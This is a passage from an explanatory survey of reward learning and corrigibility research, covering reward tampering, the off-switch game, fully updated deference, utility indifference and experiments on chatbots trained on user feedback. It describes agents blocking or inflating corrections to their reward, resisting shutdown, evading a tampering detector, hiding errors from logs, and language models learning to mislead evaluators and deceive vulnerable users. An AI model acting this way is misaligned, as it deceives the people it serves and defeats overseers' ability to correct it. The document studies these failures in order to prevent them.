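An agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 for a white win. If the coin lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward function gives 1 for a black win. Before the toss, the agent may press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but doesn't change which side it plays.

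The process is unriggable, because each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the switch. But an agent that presses the switch is rewarded for losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to press it. If the agent can win half its games or lose 99% of them, pressing the switch raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

Unriggability doesn't rule this out because it restricts only the average. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared unriggability to a treatment that has no average effect in a drug trial, and uninfluenceability to one that has no effect on any individual. The switch changes the reward function in every game, but the changes cancel out across heads and tails.

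Even so, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties nearly coincide. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every complete history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

The equivalent process may need odd reward functions. In the second row of the career table, for example, it uses 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function if both parents would say "banker". If they would disagree, it uses half the banker function plus half the doctor function. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so the average is the banker function, as before.

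Under the theorem's equivalent uninfluenceable process, the chess agent still presses the switch and loses on purpose, because processes with the same expected reward functions have the same best policy. The difference is that the new reward functions make this the correct thing to do. A designer therefore has to check both that the agent cannot influence the choice among reward functions and that those functions are the intended ones.

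*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that an unriggable but influenceable process is also fragile. The process in the second row is unriggable only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. If the child learns from the father's diary that he will say "doctor", asking him is now worth 1 while asking the mother is still worth 5.5, so the child can rig the result. If the parents have agreed beforehand, the diary doesn't let the child rig the result, because it reveals both answers at once.

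### Rewarding what would have been said

Any reward-learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own reward function there. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

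To apply the method, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the reward function by the history that π₀ would have produced:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

The right-hand side contains the environment and the default policy but not the agent's actual behaviour, so the agent can investigate what the default policy would have led to but cannot change it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a simulated robot can collect money or a stethoscope. Collecting money earns a reward of 10 under the banker function, and collecting the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot learns its reward function from the first parent it visits, and the father is nearer than the mother. If it visits neither, its belief remains evenly split between the two functions. The counterfactual robot's default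 policy is to go straight to the mother, so for that robot the correct reward function is whatever she would say. Both robots learned by trial and error over 1,000 runs for each prior belief, and their best policies had these results:

| Prior belief | What the standard robot does | Reward by its own estimate | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
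| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree on either answer | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could predict, because only the visit counts as evidence. In the second, it avoids asking. If it asked, the answer would be "doctor", but until then half of the banker's 10 points still count. The estimate of 4.9 is far too high, and it stays uncorrected because the robot doesn't ask.

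A fixed confidence threshold can have the same effect. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the theory, shows this with a riddle. An AI must find out whether humans want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. It will accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects him to answer "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It then does best to stop investigating, or to force the guard to change his answer before it reaches 99%.

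The counterfactual robot's good results depend on the default policy. The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers defined it that way. If they had chosen the father, the robot in the first case would have fetched the stethoscope. They also gave the robots accurate beliefs about the parents, which a real system would have to learn.

A reader commenting on the same post raises a further objection. Suppose the reward function is fixed from the start and rewards the agent for how much a human teacher smiles. The learning process is uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn, but the agent could still get more reward by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from influencing which reward function is chosen, but it does not stop the agent from manipulating people if that function rewards it for their reactions.

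### When the evidence comes from people

A user's rating of a conversation depends partly on what the agent said in it. Learning from such ratings is uninfluenceable only if the developer defines the reward by a judgement that the conversation cannot change, such as the rating the user would have given without flattery. The developer must also know how much the agent's words shift the ratings.

Suppose 60% of users would approve of an agent's advice if it were given plainly. Flattery persuades half of the rest, so 80% approve. If the developer knows that share, the correction for a faulty grader recovers the 60% and flattery gains the agent nothing, but if the developer thinks the share is only 40%, the correction gives 67% and flattery still raises the agent's reward. The developer would need an accurate estimate of how many users each form of persuasion wins over, and an agent that tries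 many forms will tend to settle on those whose effect the developer has underestimated most. Some users also have no opinion until they talk to the agent, so there is no earlier judgement to recover.

Experiments show that language models can learn to shift the judgements that determine their reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, on question answering and programming. Human approval rose after training, but correctness did not necessarily improve. Evaluators made more mistakes, especially by accepting wrong answers as right, and on question answering they made more of these mistakes with full confidence. A model trained on a reward without the original reward's flaws misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

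Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose feedback they could win this way. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read one conversation with each of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Neither experiment shows how often current systems do this, because real people may respond differently from simulated ones and both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

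### Separating feedback from optimization

Developers can avoid much of this problem by collecting the feedback first and optimizing afterwards. When a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, the language model can still exploit the reward model's errors, but it can't change the ratings already collected or the estimate based on them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that learning a reward function and optimizing for it usually happen at different stages.

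The separation does not remove influence already present in the old ratings. If raters preferred confident answers, the reward model will score confidence highly, and the language model can learn to mislead people without changing any ratings. Developers also have reasons to mix the stages. One reason, according to the online reference work Arbital, is that an AI system should be able to ask its users when it is uncertain. The essay *The Era of Experience*, which *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and criticises, goes further by proposing to adjust the reward function with users' feedback while the agent learns.

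In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues found a way to keep some separation during online learning. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval.

Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 5, while a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 100 to whatever score the system records next. An agent that receives feedback on the action it takes will learn to tamper, because 100 is more than 5. With separate draws, an agent that tampers 10% of the time adds 10 points on average to the score of any action it asks about. The honest action then scores 15 and the tampering action 10, so training favours honesty. In general, if c is the amount added by tampering and k the action the agent asks about, the average effect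 of c on the training update is

$$E[c]\;E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]=0.$$

The expression is a product because the two draws are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks records the feedback, so an agent can tamper with it by moving a block. The table gives the results for their main task.

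| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that no agent can alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector reliably caught an ordinary tampering agent, but an agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving both blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from using approval. Both approval agents considered only the approval of their next action, so they had no reason to plan towards a later chance to tamper, although the first still tampered when a chance came up along its way. Drawing the actions separately removed most of the remaining tampering. Google DeepMind researchers have since developed a related method called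 MONA, which David Lindner discussed with Filan (2025). It also combines short-sighted optimization with approval that takes later consequences into account.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the score of every possible action equally, but persuasion often shifts some scores more than others. For example, an agent that convinces a user that share prices always rise will raise the user's approval of advice to buy shares but not of advice to save. Separate draws don't remove the incentive to persuade users in this way. The overseer must also be able to judge an action's long-term effects. In the experiment, a program trained on the true rewards made these judgments.

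Short-sighted optimization has its own weakness, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate with clickbait in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait attracts users immediately but later loses their trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it even though a system that looks further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues also show that ratings collected in advance can be an unsafe standard. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. He rates the first exposure at −100, but as a believer he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead, while one that maximises his initial preferences does not show him the theories. But if the developer first measured his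 preferences when he was already a believer, the system will keep him a believer and try to convert him again if he changes his mind. Collecting new ratings may not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

One remedy is to judge the system by the preferences people would have had without it, which applies the envelope instruction to people. This allows for changes of mind that would have happened anyway. But the system gets no credit for helping people improve their preferences, which is part of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system could sometimes only do nothing.

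## Whether an agent accepts correction of its objective

When a developer finds a fault in a reward function, the obvious remedy is to correct it, but an agent that is still running may know the correction is coming. If its learning process is riggable, the agent can try to influence what the new function will be. Depending on how it evaluates its plans, it may also try to prevent the change or act as if no change were coming.

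### Agents that foresee or ignore a change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define these kinds of agent precisely. Let Rₜ be the reward function in force at time t and sₜ the state of the world. At time k, a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it expects to receive:

$$\sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t).$$

The agent can increase this sum by changing the future reward functions as well as by changing the world. One remedy is to make the agent judge all future states by its current function:

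$$\sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t).$$

Higher rewards under tomorrow's reward function would not increase this second sum. But the agent's actions tomorrow will still follow that function, so the agent needs some assumption about them. An agent that foresees the change predicts what it will do under the new function, while one that ignores the change plans as if it would keep following the current function.

Suppose a robot works for two days and can deliver ten rocks or ten diamonds a day. Its reward function mistakenly gives a reward of 1 per rock and 0 per diamond. Overnight the user will correct it to give 1 per diamond and 0 per rock. Today the robot can use the time it takes to deliver two rocks to block the correction, or to inflate it so that each diamond gives 100. The table gives the total each agent expects from each plan.

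| Agent | Leave the correction alone | Block it | Inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 + 10 = 20 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 1,000 = 1,008 |
| Judges by today's function, foresees the change | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Judges by today's function, ignores the change | 10 + 10 = 20 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

The foreseeing agent blocks the correction because diamonds are worth nothing under today's function. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) suggests picturing an agent with changing values as a series of agents, each determining the next one's values. In those terms, the foreseeing agent prevents a successor with different aims from taking over. The ignoring agent expects to deliver rocks tomorrow whether or not the function changes, so it gains nothing by blocking the correction. The next day it delivers diamonds, as the user wants.

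In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent moves around a grid. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, and the agent can also alter the function itself. The best standard agent alters it to reward both rocks and diamonds and collects both. The best foreseeing agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while the best ignoring agent collects diamonds.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour, and that it rewards states of the world rather than features of the function itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, other agents can read the function. Even an ignoring agent may then have an incentive to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

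An agent that ignores a coming change to its reward function also plans badly. Suppose the robot can spend half of today building a cart that doubles tomorrow's rock deliveries but cannot carry diamonds. It expects to deliver 5 rocks today and 20 tomorrow, so it builds the cart. The user then changes its objective to diamonds, and it delivers only 10 of them tomorrow. A robot that planned for the correction would have built a diamond cart. It would also have had a reason to protect its reward function from accidents, which the agent that ignores changes lacks. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether such protection matters more than the user's freedom to make changes.

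A developer may produce either kind of agent without intending to. Q-learning, a common training algorithm, values an action by assuming that the best known action will follow. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes, while some versions of SARSA may produce agents that foresee them.

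### The off-switch game

Both of these agents take their current reward function as given. An agent can instead treat its reward function as an uncertain estimate of what people want, which makes a correction useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action without knowing its value, U, to a human. The robot's objective is to maximise value for the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

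Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human never makes mistakes, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

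The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and human error can then reverse it.

| Chance that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In general, if the action is good with probability p and the human errs with probability e, acting yields 10(2p − 1) and waiting yields 10(p − e). Waiting is better only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be bad (e < 1 − p). In the last row the robot acts alone, which can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

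A fixed error rate is crude, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) its slope. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

$$\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random, like lightning striking the switch. The first term is the gain from the human's knowledge, which is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

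A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then do less good. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

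In the off-switch game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that should delete files on a human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

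| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff is then 1. The assistant does best if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused because the code might have been modern. The best plan therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

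In this example, the assistant can always defer if it can tell the human which type of code it has, because the human can then make the right decision in all four cases, which yields 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best plans when the human knows everything the assistant knows, or when the assistant can communicate all of it.

Partly improving the human's information or the assistant's ability to communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant goes from always deferring to almost never deferring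 when one more message is added to those it can send.

Both sides want the same thing in this model, so the human gets a better result when the assistant defers less. Less deference becomes dangerous if the assistant is wrong about what the human wants, because nobody can stop the actions it takes without asking. The model has only one round and assumes that asking has no downside. If questions took up the human's time, the assistant would have another reason to act without asking.

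### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. In the example with a 60% chance of a good action and a 5% error rate, waiting yields 5.5. Disabling the switch and reliably learning U would yield 6, minus any utility lost in learning it, so the robot would do this if the loss were less than 0.5.

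The objection known as fully updated deference generalises this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk, is its best-known defender. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI system that considers three reward functions possible. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right.

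Suppose the system could score 100 on either remaining function but would then score 0 on the other, and that a compromise would score 50. Guessing also yields 50 on average. If people would score 60 on the right function without the system's help, shutting down yields 60, which is better than guessing or compromising. The system could also avoid shutdown, find out which function is right and then pursue it, scoring 100 minus any points lost in finding out. This is better than shutting down if it loses fewer than 40 points. Adding more possible functions makes guessing worse but does not affect this last option.

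The argument has these premises:

1. The system maximises its expected score over the reward functions it considers possible.
2. People's behaviour is evidence about which function is right. Otherwise, reaching for the switch would tell the system nothing, and it would have no reason to defer.
3. The system can collect this evidence while it keeps running, and it can prevent people from shutting it down in the meantime.
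4. Once it has the evidence, it expects to do better by that function than people would.
5. It can foresee all this before it has the evidence.

The system therefore resists shutdown now, even while it is uncertain. This is dangerous if the reward function it eventually settles on is far from what people want, because its initial uncertainty then protects them no more than a fixed, wrong reward function would.

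If a designer tries to block the argument by making the system believe that it can never learn which function is right, the system also loses its reason to defer, according to Arbital. If people's behaviour carries no information about the right function, the system has no reason to think they would do better. It would then pursue the probability-weighted average of the functions as if that average were its fixed goal.

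Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes replies by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch game. He argued that continuing to observe is an action that the game covers. If observing might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the system should ask first, unless it is already certain of the answer. Yudkowsky responded that the system will stop learning once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can plan for that moment. Russell's reply therefore works while people may still know something relevant that the system cannot find out otherwise, but it does not settle what happens afterwards.

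Russell also rejected the premise that the system ends up with a very wrong function. He argued that this could happen only if its designers assigned the true function zero probability at the start. If the final function is nearly right, people may get far more of what they want than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone can now state would end far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce a system that needs no correction rather than one that accepts it, so if a single line of code were missing, people might be unable to restore it.

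According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the system could arrive at a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This could happen even if the system gives the truth some initial probability, because if it misinterprets the evidence, further evidence can make it more confident in a wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues raise the same difficulty for agents that learn the intended reward function directly. These agents never observe that function, so they cannot learn from data how people's behaviour relates to it, and the designer has to specify the relation.

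Yudkowsky's conclusion thus depends heavily on how good the learning rule is, though his point that uncertainty alone does not guarantee obedience holds whether the rule is good or bad. How soon this matters depends on how much the system still has to learn and whether it can resist correction. Astral Codex Ten noted that the usual methods of training current systems offer no natural place to specify uncertainty about a reward function. Russell answered that this is a limit of deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that designers can program more directly.

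### Utility indifference

Another way to make an agent accept correction is to ensure that it gains nothing by resisting. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent system could take control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and examines the case of an agent with a shutdown button. Under the paper's five conditions, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent the press, and have no reason to cause it. Any new agents it builds should also obey the button. If no one presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

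Let U_N be the agent's score for its normal goal and U_S its score for shutting down properly. If the agent expects 10 from normal operation and 1 from shutdown, it has a reason to prevent the press. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 gives it a reason to cause the press, perhaps by frightening its programmers. Soares and colleagues' version therefore adds a compensation to the shutdown score. For a first action a, this is

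$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a]-E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a].$$

Here the compensation is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It will not give up any progress on its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the compensation is the same whatever it does next.

Soares and colleagues found two serious failures. One is that the agent will not give up any of its expected score to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines. Software that obeys the button scores 10 in normal operation and 1 in shutdown. Slightly faster software that ignores the button scores 10.1 and −100. With the faster software, the compensation rises to 110.1, so the agent expects 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed, and it chooses that software. The compensation makes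 up for a drop of any size in the shutdown score.

The other failure is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The compensation makes the score after a press 10 too, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

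Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the second problem. For example, the compensation could be what the agent would have scored if the button had not worked, which is still 0 after tails. They considered the first problem harder, because it arises from the compensation itself. Researchers have since developed designs that provably meet all five conditions under explicit assumptions, so these failures do not show that the conditions are incompatible.

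Some more recent designs keep obedience separate from the task reward and rank it higher, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. This would stop the agent from choosing the faster software. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that puts preserving its shutdown button above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that the button works. They also point out that proper shutdown is hard to define, because an agent constructing a building could endanger people by stopping all its machines at once.

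The main advantage of the agent in the off-switch game is that it learns about what people want when they press the button, whereas the indifferent agent learns nothing from the press. But the indifferent agent's obedience does not depend on uncertainty about its goal, so it will shut down even if it is completely certain of a wrong one, provided the button still works.

### When the estimated quantity disappears

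Each of these designs assumes that the agent's model of the world contains the things its reward function refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens when the agent replaces that model. A goal defined in terms of the old model's ontology (the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world) may have no clear meaning in the new model, and the agent has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

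Imagine an agent built by eighteenth-century physicists who believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that nobody could create or destroy. They built it to maximise the amount of caloric in a tank, but it then discovers modern physics, in which no such fluid exists. Energy and entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder) each share some of caloric's properties, but maximising one can require different choices from maximising the other. For example, if the agent lets a gas expand into an empty part of an insulated tank, the gas's entropy rises while its energy stays the same.

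The agent cannot treat this as ordinary uncertainty about its reward. It could learn from more measurements how much energy and entropy the tank contains, but not which of them it should maximise. It could give each a 50% weight, but the two have different units, so the result would depend on how it converted one into the other. The martingale property does not apply either, because the quantity no longer exists.

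*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining a goal by specifications that the agent matches to objects in whatever model it learns. This could work for diamonds, which an agent could recognise by their crystal structure in a model made of atoms. But nothing in the new model fits the whole specification of caloric, so someone has to decide which parts of the specification matter.

The agent could ask its users. If they wanted caloric to keep a house warm, they can tell it to regulate the room temperature instead, which corrects the reward function by returning to its original purpose. If they valued caloric for its own sake, they have to decide what to value now, and their answer is a new choice rather than a better estimate of an old preference.

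## Judging actions by forecast or by result

A developer who knows what an agent should achieve still has to decide when to reward it. An ex ante reward is based on someone's forecast of how an action will turn out, while an ex post reward is based on the result once it is known.

### Luck, delay and faulty results

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. It can install an update by a careful method, which works 90% of the time, or by a quick one, which works 60%. It chooses the careful method and the server fails anyway. A reward based on results penalizes this choice, although it was the right one. If the agent tries each method once, the careful method gets the better result 36% of the time and the worse result 6% of the time. The other 58% of the time, both succeed or both fail, and the agent learns nothing about which is better.

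Luck averages out over many attempts, but this takes a long time when disasters are rare. Suppose skipping a backup usually raises the reward from 10 to 11, but one time in a hundred the reward is -1,000. The average reward for skipping is then only 0.89. There is about a 60% chance that 50 attempts all go well, and the agent gets the higher reward for skipping the backup each time. Some results also arrive too late to be useful. Advice about a pension may take 30 years to prove right or wrong, and by then nobody will be training the model that gave it.

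Someone who knows the odds can immediately score a careful method at 0.9 and a quick one at 0.6. If the forecast is efficient, rewarding it gives the same average reward as waiting for the result, with less noise. But real forecasts are often inefficient, and an agent may be able to influence them, so there is reason to wait. Waiting doesn't guarantee an accurate score either, because a harmful plan can score very well if the agent switches off the software that records failures.

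### Forecasts that a chatbot can inflate

When a developer asks people to rate a conversation as soon as it ends, they have to guess how well the advice will work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a chatbot can raise its ratings by making this guess too optimistic. Let s be the state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the value the user can expect from then on. The foresight value is

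$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],$$

where b is the user's own belief about the world. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=E_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)],$$

where P comes from a world model, a program that predicts events, which has not read the conversation. In both formulas the conversation affects what the user does. Only in the first does it also affect how likely the user's plans seem to work.

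Suppose a television has a 30% chance of having the resolution a customer needs, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Buying is worth −0.4 on average, so a customer who knows the odds buys nothing and gets 0. If a chatbot's claims make the customer 95% sure that the television has the right resolution, the foresight value rises to 0.9 and the customer buys, but the hindsight value is still −0.4.

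Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer needs one particular feature and cannot see the table. The true utility of the conversation is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price the customer paid. In one case, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77. The table did not state the resolution of the third television, which cost $1,010. A chatbot that had learned from immediate feedback said it had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

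A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. Depending on the version of the training, it chose between them either as soon as they ended or after deciding what to buy and learning how the purchase turned out. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B, the model being trained. PPO trains the language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and DPO trains it on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

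| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Customers would have done better on average with a chatbot that talked everyone out of buying. Training on immediate feedback also did harm outside shopping. Another model, Llama-3-8B, correctly identified false answers 57% of the time on a question-answering test before this training and 50% afterward, compared with 58% after training on simulated outcomes.

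In a study with 200 people, each participant received a product requirement, questioned one of two chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The study used these returns to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
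|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who had only the immediate ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. The study used just ten scenarios with prewritten replies, and nobody spent their own money, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real shops. The study does show that the false claims misled both people and the simulated customer.

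### What a simulation can and cannot replace

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because exposing people to the real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical. They argue that the simulation does not have to be accurate, because the world model that produces it is not given the chatbot's statements, so the chatbot cannot increase its reward by distorting the world model's predictions. When they used the chatbot's own smaller model to simulate outcomes in PPO training, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

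The argument covers persuasion but not the simulation's own mistakes. If a world model overrates a fashionable diet, the chatbot will get a higher reward for recommending it, even if it persuades no one of anything false. Training will also push the chatbot toward such advice, just as it pushes models to exploit errors in any reward model. The shop hardly tests this danger, because its product table determines whether a purchase was good, whereas no such table exists for medical or career advice.

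A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, and each reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, stopping after N steps can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10, and the limit on the error from what the simulation leaves out is about 2.5 after one year and 0.2 after three. Errors in the events it does include are additional.

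### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The year before, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed a related problem, in which the evaluator does not know what has already happened. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so the log may be empty even when the installation has failed.

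Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and leaves an empty log, while a failed one is worth 0. An evaluator who believes that 20% of empty logs hide a failure will score each empty log at 0.8, so a hidden failure scores 0.8 and a visible one scores 0. If half of all installations fail and the agent hides every failure, an evaluator who works this out will score each empty log at 0.5. The agent still gains by hiding a failure, because a visible one scores 0.

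Liang and colleagues point out that in this earlier work, everything that matters to the user has already happened by the time the evaluator gives a score. They extended the concern to advice whose effects come later. Waiting for those effects helps when the evaluator will eventually see them clearly, as a customer does when the television arrives, but it does not help the person reading the log, because the agent can hide later errors in the same way.

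### Optimizing one step at a time

An agent that earns reward from later results has a reason to influence how those results look. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that reason. Where Liang and colleagues replace a forecast with a simulated result, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace results with a forecast. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent picks the action a that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

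$$r(s_i,a)+E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

A MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

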